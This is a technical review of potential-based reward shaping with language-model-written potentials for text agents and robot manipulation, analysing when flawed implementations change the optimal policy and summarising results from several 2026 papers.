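*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a potential to guide language-model agents in two text environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). For each task, a model reads one successful expert run and writes a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. In a task with a cup, finding the cup is worth 0.10 and picking it up is worth 0.25. During training, another model reads the agent's history and picks the most advanced milestone reached, and that milestone's value is the potential Φ. In tests, this second model picked the right milestone 87% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld.

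Zhao and colleagues compared this method with GRPO, a common training method that gives every step of an attempt the same credit, based on the final outcome. The milestones raised the success rate for all three agents in both environments, by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points, averaged over three runs. Even the best agents failed more than a quarter of the tasks. Their method also gives each step its own credit, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the potential.

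The method loses the theorem's guarantee, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. The shaping term uses γ = 0.99, but the learner adds up rewards with a smaller discount factor, 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405. Each term therefore equals a correct shaping term for the smaller factor plus 0.0495 times the next state's potential, which is a small reward at every step for being near the goal. An agent that reaches a potential of 0.9 on its first step and stays there without ever finishing gets a return of 0.75, while an agent that shows no progress for 19 steps and succeeds on the twentieth gets 0.62. Well-chosen milestones make such a late jump unlikely, but the theorem no longer rules out a higher return for never finishing.

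### When the subgoal changes

The potential in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* depends on the current subgoal as well as the state. A language model plans a list of subgoals, such as picking up a key and then unlocking a door, and rates from 0 to 1 how close the agent is to completing the current one. The paper proves policy invariance for potentials of this kind. Its algorithm, however, computes the shaping term with the same subgoal g on both sides:

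γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

This works as long as the subgoal stays the same. Suppose the agent arrives in s′ at step t, completes subgoal g there and receives a new subgoal g′. The arrival added Φ(s′, g) to the discounted sum, but the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′). A term remains at every switch:

γᵗ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)]

The old subgoal is complete and scores close to 1, while the new one usually scores close to 0, so the leftover term is a bonus for completing a subgoal. Whether and when the agent collects the bonus depends on the policy.

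The bonus matters when a plan includes unnecessary subgoals, and the paper's planner wrote many. Its plans for 20 grid-world tasks averaged eight subgoals, about five of which matched nothing in a hand-written reference plan. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the task reward is 1. An agent that ignores an unnecessary subgoal and reaches the goal in 10 steps earns a discounted reward of 0.91, leaving out the shaping total that all policies share. Another agent completes the subgoal on step 5 and reaches the goal on step 20, for a discounted task reward of 0.83. If the score drops from 1 to 0.1 at the switch, the second agent also collects a leftover of 0.86, so the detour becomes the better policy.

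The repair is to pair each state with the subgoal that applies in that state:

γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g)

The terms added and subtracted at the switch then cancel, and the sum over T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T, g_T) − Φ(s₀, g₀), whatever subgoals came in between. Shaping no longer rewards the detour, so the direct route is best again.

The two remaining conditions are that the potential must be 0 at the end of an episode and that the choice of the first subgoal must not depend on the policy, because Φ(s₀, g₀) has to be the same for every policy. A planner that picks an easier first subgoal for agents that did badly earlier would break the second condition. The learner also needs to observe whatever determines the next subgoal. In the published algorithm, this includes the rest of the plan, the time until the next scheduled replanning and the number of steps spent on the current subgoal. Without this information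 the optimum is still correct, but situations that look identical to the learner can have different returns.

As a side effect, the repair penalizes completing a subgoal, because the potential then drops from about 1 to about 0. Adding the number of completed subgoals to Φ, as Zhang and colleagues specify in their prompt, removes this penalty.

The paper checks its proof on a problem with three states in a row, where the agent can move forward or stay. The best policy was the same under all four potentials it tried. But this problem has no subgoals, so it cannot reveal the fault at a switch between subgoals. The test also misses an error, which is that the end state keeps its potential instead of having a potential of 0. With γ = 0.9 and Φ = 1 everywhere, the paper reports a best return of 0.71, which is correct only if the end state keeps its potential of 1. With a potential of 0 there,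 the return would be −0.1. With the same error and Φ = −10 everywhere, moving forward would have earned 2.8 and staying forever 9, so the best policy would have changed.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* offers no evidence about learning speed. Its training experiment ran without shaping because scoring every step with a language model on ordinary processors would have taken weeks.

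### Potentials that change while the robot learns

The same leftover appears if a model revises the potential in the middle of an episode. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues, 2026), a language model set the weights of five hand-written features, such as distance to a target and crowding, and the weighted sum served as Φ for a team of agents. Without shaping, the team succeeded 74.4% of the time at spreading out over several landmarks. When the language model kept revising the weights during training, success fell to 15.2%. Smoothing the changes raised it to 86.7%.

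The shaping rewards were only about 5% as large as the task reward, so they did not overwhelm it. Keddouri and colleagues blame the changing potential and the replay buffer, which held up to 5,000 episodes with rewards computed under old weights. If the weights changed only between episodes, the shaping terms within each episode still cancelled, and the buffer is the more likely cause. Müller and Kudenko avoid the buffer problem by recomputing stored rewards.

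Shaping helped most where the team learned almost nothing from the task reward alone. In a foraging task, success rose from 0.1% to 95.9% with smoothed weights. In a combat game that the team already won 98.8% of the time, shaping made little difference.

According to Bahrpeyma, reward normalisation can also break the guarantee. Many training programs divide each reward by a running estimate of how much rewards vary. Suppose a state has a potential of 10, and the divisor falls from 2 to 1 while the robot is there. Leaving discounting aside, the robot gains 5 on arrival and loses 10 on departure. Dividing both the task reward and the shaping term by the same fixed number would be harmless.

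These experiments support using the potential-based form to protect the optimum, provided the code follows it exactly. They provide little evidence about traps, because none of the groups searched its potential for them. Lin came closest by mapping the scores across a grid, but did so for simulated rankings. A directed search for counterexamples would take far less computation than the training runs and would have found the trap above the object in the pick-up program.

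## Why the guarantees weaken in robot manipulation

The navigation-function theorems describe a robot that moves itself to a goal. In manipulation, the robot has to move something else, such as a drawer, a peg or a light bulb, and can do so only by touching it. The shaping theorem still holds, because its proof assumes nothing about how the robot gets from one state to the next. But the progress condition, which requires every non-goal state to have some action that raises Φ, does depend on the physics.

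### Objects that move only when touched

Suppose Φ is minus the distance in centimetres from a block to its goal, and the block is 20 centimetres away. Until the hand touches the block, every movement leaves Φ at −20. The progress condition fails at all these states, and so does the navigation-function requirement that critical points be non-degenerate. With γ = 0.99, shaping gives the same 0.2 points for every action before contact, so the learner has to find the block by chance.

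Reward programs usually deal with this by adding the distance from hand to object, which can create a trap. For example, suppose a fingertip that cannot grip has to push a square block 6 centimetres wide to the right. It starts at the middle of the block's right face, 3 centimetres from the centre. Pushing from there moves the block away from its goal, and to reach the left face the fingertip has to go round a corner, which is 4.2 centimetres from the centre. Every small move therefore lowers Φ. Measuring the distance to the left face instead does not help, because the straight line to it runs through the block, which acts like the flat wall that stopped Khatib's robot. A potential based on the shortest path around the block does not have this trap.

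Contact also means that a small change in position can abruptly change the effect of an action. If a peg is within half a millimetre of the centre of its hole, pushing down may move it a centimetre. If it is slightly farther off, it hits the rim and stops. A grid check then can't usefully bound how fast the available gain in Φ changes between grid points, even if Φ itself is smooth. A Lyapunov proof is also difficult, because the equations of motion change whenever the contacts do. If each of five fingertips can be off an object, stuck to it or sliding along it, there are 243 combinations, and the proof has to cover each one and the transitions between them.

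### Navigation functions for assembly

Grasping changes the free space too. A gripper and the part it holds move as one larger body, so a gap that the empty gripper fits through may be too narrow once it holds a part. Since a navigation function is defined for a single free space, the robot needs a different function for each part it might hold.

Koditschek, who had developed navigation functions with Rimon, studied this problem in *An Approach to Autonomous Robot Assembly* (1994). The paper starts with pieces on a line, like beads on a wire, and a robot on a separate parallel line. The robot has fewer motors than there are pieces to move, so it must keep leaving one piece to fetch another. No single smooth control rule can do this, so Koditschek used a two-level controller in which the upper level chooses a piece and the lower level moves it. The paper proves that this controller never makes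 pieces collide and can reach any arrangement that doesn't require them to pass through one another.

Bozma and Koditschek (2001), in *Assembly as a noncooperative game of its pieces*, put the robot on the same line as the parts, where it can get in their way. Their controller has a navigation function for approaching each part and another for carrying it. It repeats three steps:

1. Choose a part, favouring the one whose potential has the steepest slope.
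2. Approach the part and grip it.
3. Carry it towards its place until it arrives or gets stuck, then choose again.

In this scheme, the controller switches to another part when it reaches a local minimum. Bozma and Koditschek proved that, for two parts on a line, each part arrives after at most two moves if the goal arrangement is possible, and that the robot stops instead of shuttling between the parts forever if it is impossible.

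They could only simulate the same method on a flat table. A disc-shaped robot arranged six discs into six layouts of increasing difficulty, with 25 random starts for each. It completed every feasible arrangement, but the parts travelled about five times the straight-line distance to their goals, and the robot about 30 times that distance. Sometimes the robot had to move a correctly placed part out of the way to let another through. A potential based on the sum of the parts' distances from their goals would get worse at that point, so it would have a trap there.

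Karagöz, Bozma and Koditschek (2004) built the planar version with a real mobile robot and a camera, and report in *Feedback-Based Event-Driven Parts Moving* that it worked reliably despite inaccurate sensing. Their controller is still designed to avoid collisions, but they had no proof that it always finishes the task. They also note that rearrangement problems of this kind are PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with unlimited time and an amount of memory polynomial in the problem's size.

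This hardness also limits what we can expect from a reward-writing model. A navigation function in LaValle's sense is infinite exactly where the goal is out of reach, so its value at the start shows whether the task is possible. A method that quickly wrote such a function for every scene, in a form that was quick to evaluate, would therefore solve a PSPACE-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. Writing one for a particular scene may still be easy, especially if the scene has few objects and plenty of room.

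The assembly work also relies on strong assumptions, none of which holds for fitting a light bulb into a socket. The parts are discs, the gripper can grasp them from any side or needs only a simple alignment, and the proofs assume that the robot knows exactly where everything is.

### A potential from five demonstrations

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes FLORA, which has a language model write a potential for such tasks from five successful demonstrations. The potential is a short program. The language model writes its structure, and a numerical search tunes its constants. The program's inputs are the three-dimensional paths of points on the gripper, the object and the target, which software tracks in camera images.

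FLORA scores each program on the demonstrations without training a robot. A program scores well if it identifies the right stage of the task, if its potential rises over time, and if few steps get a negative shaping reward. The language model then receives the best programs with their scores and writes new programs. The process takes one to eight hours per task.

All of these scores come from runs that were meant to succeed, so they give little information about states that a learner reaches by mistake. For a broader test, Xu and colleagues compared how the learned reward and the simulator's standard reward ranked 30 simulated runs per task, made up of successes, partial successes and random movements. On a lever-pulling task with the objects moved to new positions, a program learned from clean demonstrations had a rank correlation of 0.92, while one learned from five noisy demonstrations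 had only 0.13. The second program's potential still rose perfectly with time along the successful runs, so a test that only follows an expert's path would have passed both programs.

The resulting rewards nevertheless trained robots well. On four easy Meta-World tasks, the success rate was 96%, which Xu and colleagues describe as a 22% improvement on the best competing reward. On four hard tasks it was 42%, nearly double the best competitor's. They then trained a seven-joint Franka robot arm on three real tasks. The table gives successes in 20 attempts. ReWiND, a reward model that scores progress from video, was trained here on the same demonstrations and a large robot dataset.

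| Task | Training time | Success reward only | ReWiND | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a box | 20 min | 0 | 8 | 20 |
| Open a box | 60 min | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 20 min | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Insert a peg | 60 min | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 40 min | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unscrew a bulb | 60 min | 0 | 0 | 9 |

To unscrew the bulb, the arm has to grip it, turn it several times and put it on the table. Luck in the 20 attempts probably doesn't explain a difference of 9 to 0. But the attempts measure how good one trained policy is, not how often training produces a good one. The learner also started with 20 demonstrations of the bulb task, so it did not have to discover the first grasp by itself.

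The potential also carried over to changed scenes. Xu and colleagues reused the box-opening reward with the box in two new positions, with the camera turned by almost 45 degrees, and with two unfamiliar boxes. After 30 minutes of new training in each case, the arm succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts. With ReWiND, it succeeded in 10 attempts in one case and at most 2 in each of the others. A certified potential would need to be reusable in this way to justify the work of proving it.

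### Potential collapse

In many manipulation tasks, one slip can turn near-success into failure, as when a peg at the mouth of its hole falls back onto the table. Xu and colleagues argue that ordinary potential-based shaping handles such tasks badly because the shaping total depends only on the first and last states of an episode. An arm that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment ends in a low-potential state, as does an arm that never touches the object, so both collect nearly the same total. Xu and colleagues call this "potential collapse" and say that it keeps the learner from crediting partial success.

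The equal totals follow from the shaping theorem, and they are correct because both attempts failed and so are worth 0 under the task reward. The rewards for individual steps still show which action was the mistake. If the potential is 0 on the table and 0.9 at the hole, the arm earns positive rewards while it lifts the peg and loses 0.9 on the step where it drops the peg. FLORA's learning algorithm can use this difference because it updates its estimates from individual steps.

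Potential-based shaping can still mislead a learner that counts only the rewards within a fixed number of steps. Suppose an attempt to insert the peg succeeds half the time, earning 1 point and ending the episode, and otherwise drops the peg for good. With γ = 0.99 and Φ = 0.9 at the hole and 0 after either outcome, the shaped reward is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for success and −0.9 for a drop, so trying averages −0.4. Holding the peg still at the hole earns −0.009 per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −0.9 over an endless episode, so trying is the better policy. But the learner has to look 59 steps ahead before trying seems better than waiting.

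This problem arises because the potential doesn't account for the risk of a slip. Under the optimal-value potential, Φ at the hole would be 0.5, the true chance of success. Trying would then average 0 and waiting would average −0.005 per step, so trying would immediately look better. A program that computes Φ only from the peg's distance to its final position will set Φ too high at positions from which the peg is likely to fall.

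### Milestones

Xu and colleagues' remedy is to remember the best progress so far. They divide the range of the potential into equal levels, called milestones, and let m be the highest level the arm has reached in the episode. A second potential, Ψ(m), is the sum of the bonuses for all milestones up to m. The shaping term becomes

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m)

If the arm drops the object, Φ falls but Ψ does not. Xu and colleagues state a theorem that this reward keeps the original optimal policies, provided m is part of the state.

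Milestone bonuses can distinguish a late drop from an attempt with no grasp only when the theorem's guarantee does not apply. If Ψ meets the end-of-episode condition, so that it is 0 when the episode stops, the arm loses its milestone bonuses by the end. The total shaping reward is then the same for every policy, so it cannot distinguish the two attempts. If Ψ keeps its value at the end of an episode of N steps, the arm that dropped the object keeps a discounted bonus of γᴺΨ(m). This bonus distinguishes the two attempts, but the theorem no longer guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

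For example, suppose there are five milestones worth 1 point each, and success earns 1 point. A cautious arm always reaches the fourth milestone and never finishes. A bold arm finishes in 20% of its attempts and otherwise knocks the object away before reaching the first milestone. Under the task reward, the bold arm is better, with an average of 0.2 against 0. If the arms keep their milestone bonuses at the end, the cautious arm gets 4 and the bold arm averages 0.2 × (1 + 5) = 1.2. (This leaves out discounting and the ordinary potential Φ, and assumes that all attempts take equally long.)

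The proof sketch in Xu and colleagues' paper considers a task without end states and does not set the potentials to 0 when an episode stops. Their formula for the return also keeps the last state's potential. Anyone relying on the guarantee should therefore check how the code handles the final step.

On two simulated tasks, pulling a lever and inserting a peg from the side, Xu and colleagues found that training was faster and more stable with milestones than with ordinary potential-based shaping. Equal totals do not explain this improvement. It may have occurred because the bonuses enlarge the shaping rewards and change their average level, which Müller and Kudenko found can decide whether training succeeds. Or the bonuses left over at the end may have changed the task in a way that happened to help. Repeating the comparison with all potentials set to 0 on the last step would help to tell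 these explanations apart.

Milestones do not remove traps. Xu and colleagues give the example of a peg that jams halfway into its hole and has to come partly out before it can go in straight. If withdrawing the peg lowers Φ from 0.8 to 0.7, withdrawing earns −0.107, while staying jammed earns −0.008. The milestone term is the same for both moves because m cannot fall. They conclude that the reward "discourages optimal recovery strategies". Withdrawing is still the best policy if the end-of-episode condition holds, so the jam is a trap in the potential, and the optimum has not changed. They mention a similar problem with a table whose four legs can go on in any order, where the potential may penalize the other orders if every demonstration uses the same one.

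### The "semantic trap"

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, come closest to testing potential-based shaping on real robots. They trained a vision-language model on about 3,400 hours of video of robots and people. The model estimates, from camera images taken before and after a movement, how much closer the task is to completion. One demonstration adapts it to a new task. They use its running estimate of progress, from 0 to 1, as the potential.

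Rewarding plain progress, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), can make waiting in a high-progress state optimal, as in the earlier example of the gripper beside a handle. Tan and colleagues call this changed optimum the "semantic trap", although it is not a trap in the potential.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot can choose between two routes. The first takes one step to a dead end where progress is 0.9, such as a lid resting on a box at the wrong angle and unable to close. On the second, progress stays at 0 until the lid clicks shut at step 100.

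| Reward | Dead end | Finishing at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain progress | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| Plain progress and 1 point for success | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and 1 point for success | 0 | 0.37 |

Under plain progress, reaching the dead end is worth more than finishing the task, even with a reward for success. With the correct form, the robot earns 0.891 for reaching the dead end and then loses 0.009 on every later step, which adds up to 0 after discounting. (The last row sets the potential to 0 when the task ends.) The result under plain progress depends on the sudden jump. If progress rose evenly over the 100 steps, finishing would be worth 1.00 under plain progress with the success reward, more than the dead end.

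A risk of failure can have the same effect without a dead end. From a state with a progress of 0.9, a successful attempt earns 0.1 for progress and 1 for success, while a slip back to 0 loses 0.9. Under plain progress, waiting earns nothing, so if the robot can't try again after a slip, trying is worthwhile only when it succeeds more than 45% of the time. Under the correct form, waiting forever loses 0.9, the same as a certain slip, so trying is better whenever it has any chance of success.

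Tan and colleagues compared their full method to imitation learning from 50 demonstrations and to reinforcement learning with only a success reward. The real-world tasks included fitting a block onto four pegs, capping a pen and completing an electric circuit.

| Method | Success, 10 simulated tasks | Episodes needed | Success, 8 real tasks | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 31.5% | – | 9.8% | – |
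| Success reward only | 79.9% | 560 | 68.0% | 183 |
| With shaping | 81.0% | 395 | 95.2% | 150 |

"Episodes needed" is the number of episodes a method took to reach 80% of its own final success rate. In simulation, shaping mainly saved time, since the final rates are almost equal, but on the real robots it also raised the final rate. The real robots did not learn entirely alone, because people could step in during training to correct unsafe movements.

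The most relevant result is an ablation in which Tan and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on three real tasks. The full method succeeded in 85.0% of attempts. Removing the policy-invariant form lowered the rate to 41.3%, the largest drop from any removal. They report that the robot learned to reach "good-enough" states and stopped there, as we would expect if the optimum had changed.

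They do not say exactly which reward replaced the correct one. If it was plain progress, the two formulas differed by at most 0.02 points per step, because the real robots trained with γ = 0.98. Such a small difference would be easy to overlook in a training log. The result is good evidence for using the correct form, although it covers only three tasks and nobody calculated the optimum under either reward.

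### When the progress model also decides what counts as success

In *Robo-Dopamine*, the same model supplies both the success reward and the potential. The robot receives a reward of 1 when its estimated progress reaches 0.95. This lets training run without a person checking for success, but the shaping theorem then guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies for the model's success reward. If the model gives 0.96 to a pen cap that is resting on the pen but hasn't been pushed on, leaving the cap there is an optimal policy with or without shaping.

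In a separate test with a different rule for success, the model correctly sorted 167 of 180 real runs into successes, partial successes and failures. Those runs did not come from a learner that was searching for the model's mistakes. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may reach unfamiliar states that the model scores too highly. As an optional safeguard, they compare an estimate measured from the start with one measured back from the goal, and largely ignore new estimates when the two disagree. This catches errors that make the two estimates disagree, but not errors they share.

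### A potential that depends on the past

The progress estimate also depends on how the robot got to its current state. At each step, the program averages three numbers: the previous estimate updated for the latest movement, an estimate from comparing the current images with the start, and an estimate from comparing them with the goal. Suppose the two image comparisons both give 0.6, the previous estimate was 0.9, and the model detects no movement. The new estimate is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.70. If the robot keeps still, the estimate falls to 0.63, then 0.61, and approaches 0.6, so the same scene has several potentials.

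With correct pairing and the end-of-episode condition, the shaping total is still the same for every policy, because every run starts with an estimate of 0. But the guarantee applies to a state that includes the running estimate. A learner that receives only the current images may get different rewards for the same action in situations that look the same. If the training code recomputes stored rewards, it also has to keep the old estimates, because it cannot recover them from two sets of images.

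The success reward also depends on the estimate, and cancellation does not help there, so two runs can end in the same scene with only one counted as a success. Averaging limits this problem, because the estimate can reach 0.95 only if the two comparisons with the start and the goal average at least 0.925. A run's history can therefore affect whether it counts as a success only when the scene already looks nearly finished. When Tan and colleagues used only the step-by-step updates, which can accumulate errors, the success rate on the three real tasks fell from 85.0% to 70.0%.

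Some dependence on the past is hard to avoid, because cameras do not show the full state. For example, a hand can hide the object it holds. Extra viewpoints help with this. In the 180-run test, the model was right 92.8% of the time with several cameras and 83.9% with one. FLORA's tracked points have the same weakness, and Xu and colleagues suggest adding touch or joint sensors. Paternain and Ribeiro's convergence proof for navigation with noisy measurements does not cover hidden objects, because it requires errors that average out, and a hidden object stays hidden until something moves.

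Adding cameras does not help when the missing information cannot be seen at any single moment. Tan and colleagues note that one set of images may not show whether a gripper is closing or opening, or how many times a robot has scrubbed a test tube. If the tube looks the same after the first scrub as after the third, a potential computed from the current images has the same value both times, so the progress condition fails between those scrubs unless the potential includes a count. The robot also needs that count to stop at the right time.
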